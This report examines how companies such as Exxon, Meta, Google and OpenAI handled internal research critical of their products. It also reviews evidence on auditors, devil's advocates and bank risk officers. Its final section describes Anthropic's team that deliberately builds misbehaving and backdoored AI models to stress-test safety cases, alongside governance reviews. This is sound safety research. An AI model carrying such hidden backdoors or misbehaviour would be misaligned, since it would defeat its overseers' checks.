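A forecast with wide margins of error passes this test more easily than a precise one. A forecast that Exxon's staff made in 1982, without margins, narrowly failed even though it came closer to the real temperatures than most of the others. The researchers therefore also calculated a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming no warming. The 16 forecasts averaged 67%, and those from Exxon's own models averaged 72% or 75%, depending on whether the calculation corrected for wrong guesses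 about future emissions. A set of 18 academic and government forecasts averaged 69%. The earliest forecast in Exxon's files, from 1977, was much too warm.

Exxon's leaders said something different in public. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said climate projections were based on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013.

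Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023) report Exxon's response in *Study: Exxon Mobil accurately predicted warming since 1970s*. A spokesman said that Exxon's understanding had developed along with everyone else's, and that its critics had recast well-intended internal debates as a disinformation campaign. The article also reports that Oreskes had been a paid consultant to a law firm suing Exxon, and that Supran had received a grant from a foundation that helped to fund groups behind such lawsuits. These interests are a reason to check the work, which anyone can do because the memos are in public archives. But Raymond's statement is still hard to reconcile with his own scientists' models, which had never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

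The research challenged Exxon's whole business, since the company's main product caused the problem. But Exxon did not hide the research, at least at first. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and the Columbia University scientists working on the tanker project had insisted on sharing its findings freely.

Exxon's managers cut funding for its carbon dioxide research. In June 1982 an Exxon official told the head of the research that his budget would fall from $900,000 to $385,000 at once, and to $150,000 the following year. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s* compares these figures with a total research budget of more than $600 million. The company ended the tanker project before Garvey and his colleagues had finished processing the data. From 1986 to 1990, as politicians began to argue about the climate, Exxon's scientists published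 no peer-reviewed work on it.

Garvey blames the collapse of the oil market, which led Exxon to lay off staff everywhere. That explains the abruptness, but a planning document of January 1981, before those layoffs, had already advised against a larger programme, partly because there was "no near term threat of legislation to control CO2". Exxon had gone into climate science to have a say in regulation, and its interest fell when regulation looked distant. Columbia's scientists were later able to use the tanker data in several papers because they had refused restrictions at the start.

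### Meta's study of people who left Facebook

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has employed many researchers to study how its products affect users. Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that the company began Project Mercury in 2019 to study polarisation, news reading, wellbeing and daily social life. Working with the survey company Nielsen, Meta's staff had some users deactivate Facebook for a week. These users reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

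The public learned of this in November 2025, from unredacted filings in a lawsuit by American school districts. According to The National (2025), the districts allege that Meta stopped further work, did not publish the results, and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted them. They also quote an employee who insisted the findings were valid. International Business Times UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* adds that another employee allegedly asked whether keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies. The districts say Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

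Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to International Business Times UK, he argued that the week without Facebook was just a pilot for a larger project and showed only that users who already thought the site was harming them felt better after leaving it.

Stone's objection is serious. Participants know they have left Facebook, so those who expect to feel better may say that they do. But every experiment of this kind has the same weakness, and economists still run them. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in how they felt. Meta could have measured users' expectations beforehand and checked whether sceptical users improved too. A flawed pilot is usually a reason to improve the main study, and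 Stone's answer doesn't explain why Meta dropped it.

Project Mercury challenged the business itself, because it tested what happened when people stopped using the product. Other research at Meta dealt with particular features. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave the Wall Street Journal internal documents, which Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* summarises. Researchers had singled out Instagram's Explore page, which shows material chosen by software, as particularly harmful to young people. According to a slide presentation from March 2020, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

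A 2019 internal slide said, without qualification, that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta answered that this figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, and that the girls reported better effects on most of the other problems in the survey. This was a fair correction. The survey also recorded what girls believed about Instagram, which is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

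Findings about single features could also be unwelcome. Jacobs, in *Meta shut down an internal study*, reports the school districts' claim that Meta often blocked tests of more restrictive safety features because they might slow user growth. Even a small change can threaten the business if it affects a feature that keeps people scrolling.

### Google's review of its researchers' papers

Google stopped criticism at the point of publication. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington about large language models, the type of AI system that ChatGPT was later built on. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) raised several objections to making such models ever larger. Training them used a lot of energy. Their training text came from the internet in quantities too large for anyone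 to check, and it contained prejudices that the models would repeat. The models also produced fluent sentences without any grasp of meaning, and readers could easily mistake that fluency for understanding.

In 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru and her co-authors to withdraw "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models, or take the names of Google employees off it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that the paper had been submitted for internal review only a day before the deadline, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru objected to how Google had handled the review and left the company, though she and Google disagreed over whether she had resigned. The conference to which the paper had been submitted accepted it after its own peer review.

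Dean's criticism had some merit. Google engineers later calculated that an emissions figure the paper cited was far too high for Google's own data centres. Authors routinely fix such problems in revision, but Google had asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

Google's treatment of other papers makes it harder to see the argument over Gebru's paper as a dispute about scholarship. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reports that Google had begun a special review for "sensitive topics" that year, and that in at least three cases it asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Three employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy had started in June, before the argument over Gebru's paper. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting on some subjects. Insurance Journal's *Google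 Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) lists the oil industry, China, religion, recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services among the sensitive topics.

One of the papers was about software that recommends content, such as YouTube's. The draft warned that it could spread disinformation, discriminate unfairly and contribute to political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. The published version instead described how such systems could promote accurate information and fairness. Google declined to comment. A company may reasonably check papers for trade secrets and errors, but a reviewer looking for errors would worry just as much about a paper that was too favourable.

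The recommendation paper was about a type of product that Google could adjust. *Stochastic Parrots* went further and questioned the direction of research at Google and its rivals, although Google could have followed much of its advice on documenting data and still sold search advertising. The attempt to stop the paper backfired, because the row made it one of the best known in the field.

### OpenAI's economists

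The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. The company has a team that studies how AI affects jobs and the economy. The team once belonged to a group that advised on preparing for very capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI disbanded the group in 2024, the team moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left OpenAI in September 2025. Drawing on WIRED's reporting, eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* says that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's four unnamed sources said that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy, such as how many jobs it could replace. At least one other member of the team had also left. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda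 Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) quotes OpenAI's response that it had only expanded the team's scope.

None of these accounts identifies a finished study that OpenAI suppressed. Cunningham's message is good evidence of how he saw the job, but without a draft to compare with a published version, outsiders can't tell whether managers blocked results, steered people towards other questions or disagreed about quality. If the sources are right, the company stopped work at the point of publication and perhaps also discouraged it earlier, since economists who expect a refusal will soon propose safer topics.

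Unusually, the danger this research posed to OpenAI's business was mainly political. Whereas evidence that cigarettes cause cancer puts off smokers, a finding that AI can replace half of an accounts department might attract the employers who buy AI. It would be more likely to alarm voters and legislators.

### Do leaks and lawsuits teach companies to stop looking?

Many people in technology companies believe that firms that study their own faults suffer for it when the findings become public. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that one of them, a senior data analyst at Meta, told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its research on users to itself because he had seen others misinterpret it during a famous leak. He was testifying for Meta, which has an interest in that argument, but recent verdicts give the argument some force.

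In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded a young woman $6 million. The jurors relied heavily on internal documents, most of them from Meta, and assigned Meta 70% of the liability. Meta may have been more to blame, but a company lawyer could also conclude that it was held more liable because it had more research on file.

When a trial brought by American states opened in August, their lawyers accused Meta of hiding research, according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Meta settled within days for the much larger sum of $17 billion, compared with its net income of about $60 billion for all of 2025. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that 47 states took part and that Meta also agreed to stronger protections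 for children.

Some direct evidence suggests that Meta's research suffered after the Haugen leak. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former Meta researchers, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that company lawyers had restricted work on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called such claims a false narrative and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since the start of 2022. Both statements could be true, because a company can approve many studies and still refuse the most important ones. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* also reports documents in which Meta rejected staff proposals to study teenagers' health.

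The leak can't have caused everything people blame on it. According to the school districts, Meta abandoned Project Mercury in 2020, a year before Haugen's documents appeared. Exxon cut its climate research more than thirty years before journalists published the memos. Google introduced its review before the dispute over *Stochastic Parrots*. Fear of a future leak may have influenced all of these decisions, but the companies also had reason to make them because the findings were bad for business. Separating the two motives would require knowing how many studies of harm Meta's staff proposed, and how many the company approved, before and after 2021. Meta's figure of 180 covers only one division and the later period.

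Publicity sometimes leads to more research. In 2020 Twitter users complained that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces. The company's own researchers tested the software, found a modest bias towards white people and a larger one towards women, and published the results in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee and colleagues, 2021). Twitter then stopped cropping most photographs automatically. Few findings would be easier for a company to act on, because showing the whole picture cost Twitter almost nothing. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he dismissed most of the team that had done the work.

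Facebook accepted a more expensive change in January 2018, when it altered its news feed to show more from friends and family. It cited research, some by its own staff, suggesting that people feel worse after scrolling passively. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that such changes had already reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. Documents from the 2021 leak suggest that the company also made the change because it was worried that users were commenting less. Analysts inside Facebook later warned that the new system rewarded angry posts.

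According to WNYC Studios, Exxon once shelved a major natural gas project because the gas contained so much carbon dioxide that the company could not find a way to get rid of it. The finding applied to only one field, and Exxon had plenty of other gas to sell.

A company that stops studying its products can still lose in court. American judges generally expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know, whether or not it has done its own studies. Some of the heaviest penalties are for false statements. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its efforts against misinformation and hate speech. Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that the jury counted 43 million violations, and that Meta will appeal.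 A company can lower this risk by making its public statements match its research. It can also avoid research that might contradict them, which is cheaper as long as nobody outside has the data to do the same study.

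## Which safeguards for internal critics have been shown to work?

Experiments can settle whether a safeguard works, but case histories can't, because nobody can rerun the same events without the safeguard. In the best experiment, factories in western India no longer chose and paid their own auditors, and the auditors told the truth much more often. The evidence for devil's advocates is mixed, and the evidence for giving critics high rank is only correlational.

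### Who chooses and pays the critic

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off auditors who cheated. But auditors and factories told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

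The researchers and the Board tried out a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They picked about half at random for the new arrangement and left the others under the old one. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
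3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

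Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

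Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the Board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the Board was likely to act on them. The average reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

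Because the researchers tested the four parts as a package, how much each contributed is unknown. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argued that the parts depend on one another, because an auditor who faced no back-checks could take the higher fee and keep inventing the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers if auditors were not randomly assigned. They also warned that the checkers might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

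In the earlier illustration of a stubborn sponsor, an analyst paid to agree needed a 79% chance of exposure before honesty was worthwhile. In Gujarat, each reading had only a 20% chance of being checked, yet false reports still fell sharply. This smaller risk was presumably enough because the plants could no longer reward agreement.

Two non-experimental studies of credit ratings, both cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggest the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied two teams at one agency that both assessed securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the customers, and the difference between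 the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so distance from the customer may help even within one organisation.

Medicine has a longer record of sponsors paying for studies of their own products. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturers' studies of drugs and devices reached favourable results and conclusions more often than studies with other funding. The usual checks for flawed methods did not explain the difference. Some of it may be innocent, since companies have good reason to fund studies of the products most likely to succeed. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak rival, choose the outcome on which the drug looks best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

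None of these tactics requires a false measurement, so a back-check would not catch them. The Gujarat reforms succeeded with auditors who had a fixed question to answer, namely how much of each pollutant came out of a particular pipe. A sponsor who can choose the question can get a welcome answer even from an honest analyst.

### Assigned and sincere disagreement

Other experiments have tested whether a group makes better decisions when somebody argues against it. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had business students work in small groups on the problems of a company described in a written case. The groups used one of three methods:

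- **Consensus.** The members discussed the case freely until they agreed.
- **Devil's advocacy.** Half the group wrote a plan and listed its assumptions. The other half criticised both, and the first half revised the plan until everyone could accept it.
- **Structured debate**, which the researchers called dialectical inquiry. The second half had to produce a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the group then debated the two.

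Devil's advocacy and structured debate led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Structured debate also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, perhaps because it is harder to build a plan on the opposite belief than to find holes in someone else's plan. But students in the consensus groups were happier with the experience, accepted the decision more readily and were more willing to work with the same people again. Managers who care about morale might reasonably prefer consensus for minor decisions.

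The same research group then studied why argument helped. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average quality of what its members produced individually. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did significantly better than that average, and consensus groups did not. The critics seem to have helped their groups use what some members already knew. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison over time with fast-rising middle managers, and the two conflict methods again did better. This partly answers the complaint that students are not managers, though the managers were still working in a laboratory.

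Other research on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry was less consistent. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, an experiment published in Management Science, noted that earlier results conflicted and compared both methods with the traditional practice of relying on a plan from staff experts. By contrast, Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, reviewed more than 20 years of research and concluded that both methods had improved on reliance on experts. That is a fairly easy test to pass, since a group that hears a critique as well as the expert's plan has more material to think about.

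In all these experiments the critics were playing a part. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether sincerity makes a difference. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant judged how much compensation somebody should receive, and read arguments that appeared to come from other members of her group but that the researchers had written in advance. She learned from a first ballot that two of the others favoured a low sum, as she did. A third, "person B", either agreed or argued for a high sum. When B argued for a high sum, some participants believed that B was sincere and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's arguments were the same in both cases.

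Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were original and how many paraphrased the case or the other members. People who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for the view they already held instead of reconsidering it.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when listeners know what the advocate really thinks. In one version, listeners knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position. In another, they knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and in a third they didn't know the advocate's view. The researchers counted and graded the solutions that participants proposed. A sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

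The most surprising result is for the devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position. Being appointed to object seems to have weakened this person's objection, even though everybody knew the dissent was real. George Ball, the in-house doubter about Vietnam, was in much the same situation.

Groups have at least two reasons to discount an assigned critic. If a colleague objects to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, her objection triples the odds that a plan is bad, but if her job obliges her to object to every plan, her objection leaves the odds unchanged. Nemeth gives the second reason in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about her book. She says you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. A real opponent can answer back, concede a point or change her mind, so the group has to deal with her.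 Nemeth also thinks a sincere dissenter is useful even when wrong, because a majority gets much of its power from being unanimous.

Varol (2018), who summarises this research for general readers, goes too far in saying that devil's advocacy doesn't work. The claim is based on a finding that groups with an appointed advocate did little more original thinking than groups with no dissenter. Nemeth's devil's advocate, however, had no power to hold up a plan. In the 1986 experiment, half the group wrote a critique, and the plan could not go forward until the planners had dealt with it. An assigned critic may well be worth having if planners must answer the critique, but of little value if they need only listen to it.

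Sincere disagreement doesn't always improve a group's decisions. Stasser and Titus (1985) gave each member of a group different facts about several candidates, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members started out disagreeing did no better than groups whose members agreed. In later experiments of this type, a lone dissenter did help, but the researchers had given that person all the facts, so the benefit may have come from the dissenter's knowledge rather than the dissent.

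These are laboratory studies, most of them more than twenty years old. They date from before psychologists commonly announced their predictions in advance and repeated one another's work with large samples, so a modern replication would be valuable. They also leave out the main difficulty of dissent at work, because the students lost nothing by disagreeing about the compensation. The experiments suggest that a sponsor should prefer sincere dissenters, but they don't show how to get employees to dissent sincerely when their income is at risk.

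### Rank and authority

A critic whom people believe may still lack the power to stop anything. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected such things as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it.

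This may not mean that powerful risk officers made the banks safer. A cautious board might appoint a strong risk officer, but it would have avoided risky mortgages even without one. The bias could also run in the other direction, because a bank that plans to take bigger risks may strengthen its controls first, which would hide some of the controls' benefit. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared a bank's score in one year with its risk in the next. This makes it less likely that the risk caused the score, but a cautious board could still have caused both. A stronger test would need an outside event, such as a new law, that raised the rank of risk officers at some banks but not at similar ones.

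American bank regulators had by then made the critic's authority part of their advice. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. It dealt with the mathematical models that banks use to value investments, approve loans and estimate losses. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective and informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. The text, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted for its own banks in 2017 and reproduces in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), lists what such a critic needs:

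- **Incentives.** These are stronger when the critic is separate from the people who build the model, and when pay and the bank's culture reward criticism.
- **Competence.** The critic must have the technical skill to analyse the model.
- **Influence.** The critic needs formal authority, standing within the bank, and support from senior managers, so that somebody acts on the findings.

The regulators also explained why a bank shouldn't rely on a model's users to criticise it. Users tend to examine only the parts that affect their own results or pay, and they seldom question an output that favours them. A trader, for example, may not object to a model that understates the risk of his trades.

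In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in London introduced a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of its trades. Those trades lost more than $6 billion within a year. The bank's model review group had approved the model. JPMorgan's own investigation, published in 2013, found that the office had pressed for quick approval, and that this may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws. The reviewers were technically skilled and separate from the office, but they do not seem to have had enough standing to make it wait.

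On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7, which dated from 2011, with new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps effective challenge but describes it more briefly. The critic now needs expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. The regulators no longer say that pay should reward criticism. They have also dropped the warning that users may not challenge errors that benefit them, and now describe users' comments mainly as useful to model developers.

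The new guidance also puts less weight on separate reviewers. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This view has some merit, since the reviewers at JPMorgan had their own department and it did not protect them. But an examiner can check quite easily whether reviewers report to the people who built the model. The bank will always say that a review was rigorous, and that is much harder to judge from outside.

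The regulators have narrowed and weakened the guidance. According to the OCC's bulletin to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC's version of the old text generally applied to those with at least $1 billion. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. The OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

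The regulators based both versions on their experience of supervising banks and on what the industry told them. Effective challenge is a sensible list of what a critic needs, and it fits the history of failed red teams well, but the regulators did not support it by comparing banks that followed it with banks that did not.

### Which failure does each safeguard address?

A challenge can fail because the organisation forbids the question, withholds the information, suppresses the finding or ignores it. The safeguards address different failures, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

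| Safeguard | Failure it could prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Structured debate or devil's advocacy | Nobody asks the question | Small laboratory experiments with mixed results |
| Guaranteed access to data and staff | The sponsor withholds information | No direct test in these studies |
| Outside assignment, central payment and back-checks | The critic softens or falsifies the finding | One large field experiment |
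| A sincere dissenter instead of an assigned one | The group hears the challenge and dismisses it | Small laboratory experiments |
| High rank for the critic | Managers ignore the finding | A correlation among American banks |
| A duty to record reasons for rejecting a finding | Managers ignore the finding | None of these studies tests it alone |

Gujarat shows that access alone isn't enough. Under the old system, auditors could already enter the plants and take samples, but many still reported false readings. Changing how auditors are paid also has limits, because the plants would have had little reason to clean up if the Pollution Control Board had never punished anyone, however honest the auditors became.

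Almost none of this evidence concerns challenges to an organisation's core beliefs. The auditors in Gujarat compared each plant with a legal limit, and nobody asked them whether the limit was right. The students had no careers in the company they were discussing and had not spent years working on its strategy. A bank's risk officer argues about how much risk to take, but seldom about whether the bank should be in that line of business. Reviewers of bank models come closest, because they also check the theory and assumptions behind a model. But a bank can reject a bad model and keep lending, whereas Exxon could hardly have given up oil.

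A sponsor could borrow part of the Gujarat design to test its doctrine. An outside body would choose the analysts and pay them a flat fee, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of their studies using the same data. This should discourage analysts from slanting their reports to please the sponsor. It would not catch mistakes that come from a doctrine both teams share, because the second team would repeat them and appear to confirm the first team's findings.

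## How do AI developers set up internal challenge to their own safety claims?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, employs a team to look for mistakes that its ordinary safety testers might all share. It announced the Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024, with Evan Hubinger leading two other researchers. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend.) The team examines whether the tests that determine if a model needs stronger safeguards, and the promises Anthropic has attached to those tests, would be enough to deal with the danger. It doesn't run the tests itself.

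Hubinger described the job as trying to prove to Anthropic and the wider world that the company's alignment plans won't work, if that is true. He thought a serious, sceptical search that found nothing would give some reassurance but no guarantee. Few military red teams have had such clear permission to challenge doctrine.

Hubinger explains the team's method in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The team deliberately produces misbehaviour in AI models, or looks for situations in which it occurs, much as biologists often study human diseases by producing them in model organisms such as mice. Models with known faults help test a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. If the same kind of argument would also clear a faulty model, it is no good. If nobody learns to write convincing safety cases for very advanced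 systems, the faulty models at least give the company concrete evidence for pausing or taking some other drastic step.

Once engineers know about a planted fault, they can train models until it disappears without learning whether the same training would work on faults they haven't seen. The team therefore has to decide when Anthropic can safely use its examples to improve alignment methods. It judged that the benefits outweighed the risk for its first examples, a set of models with hidden "backdoors", but expected to hold back some of the more natural examples as a stricter test.

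### The review clause in Anthropic's policy

The team also reviews the reports behind particular decisions. Since September 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the October 2024 version, staff wrote a report on what a new model could do and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. Anthropic promised to ask for comments on each report from internal teams who could see the work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the final decision. Hubinger said his team was responsible for this review and called it a "second line of defense" behind the people who ran the tests and built the safeguards.

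Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, of February 2026, and amended it four times by the summer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, keeps the internal review but attaches it to a new document called a Risk Report. The company publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. The process has four steps:

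1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for any plans to develop or release models.
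4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect and remove some of the directors.

The fourth step makes findings harder to suppress, because executives who kept the criticism from the board would be breaking the policy. But the board normally hears the criticism only after the decision. The policy doesn't specify whether directors read the reviewers' own words or a summary. It also doesn't mention the stress-testing team, so Anthropic could give the review to somebody else, or close the team, without amending the policy.

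Anthropic may argue, in what it calls a marginal risk analysis, that its models add little danger because other developers' models are already dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, executives can't approve the report alone, and the board and the Trust must both approve it.

The rewrite also allows the chief executive to agree with every criticism and still train or deploy a model. Anthropic had previously committed not to do either without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, so a reviewer who showed that the safeguards were inadequate would have shown that Anthropic had to stop. Under version 3, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and a Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

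Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the lead to careless ones. The argument is serious, and the old commitment was always within the company's control because the board could revise the policy. Two firm promises to delay remain, for narrower cases. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can do the work of its own researchers, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

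When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable, and some later amendments help. Since version 3.2, of 29 April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. On its public page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) presents version 3.1 as two small clarifications, but the policy's changelog also lists a change to how the company uses internal feedback. The current text allows Anthropic to use the feedback to improve the report, which is sensible as long as the board still sees the original objections.

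Before Version 3.4, Anthropic promised that all staff with regular clearance would see the full Risk Report. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. But it also relies on readers of the full report to object if the public version leaves out something important, and a smaller group is less likely to include someone who will.

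An outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have roughly doubled the pace of its own progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this a very high bar. About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

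### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI assigns internal review to a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy, the group examines evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members from different parts of the company for one-year terms. The group can also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence.

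The advisory group makes recommendations but has no veto. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendations and decides whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the first version of OpenAI's framework already allowed the board to overrule managers. OpenAI published that version shortly after a crisis in November 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to resign after protests from staff and the public. Altman returned within days. The directors had the formal power to overrule him but could not enforce their decision.

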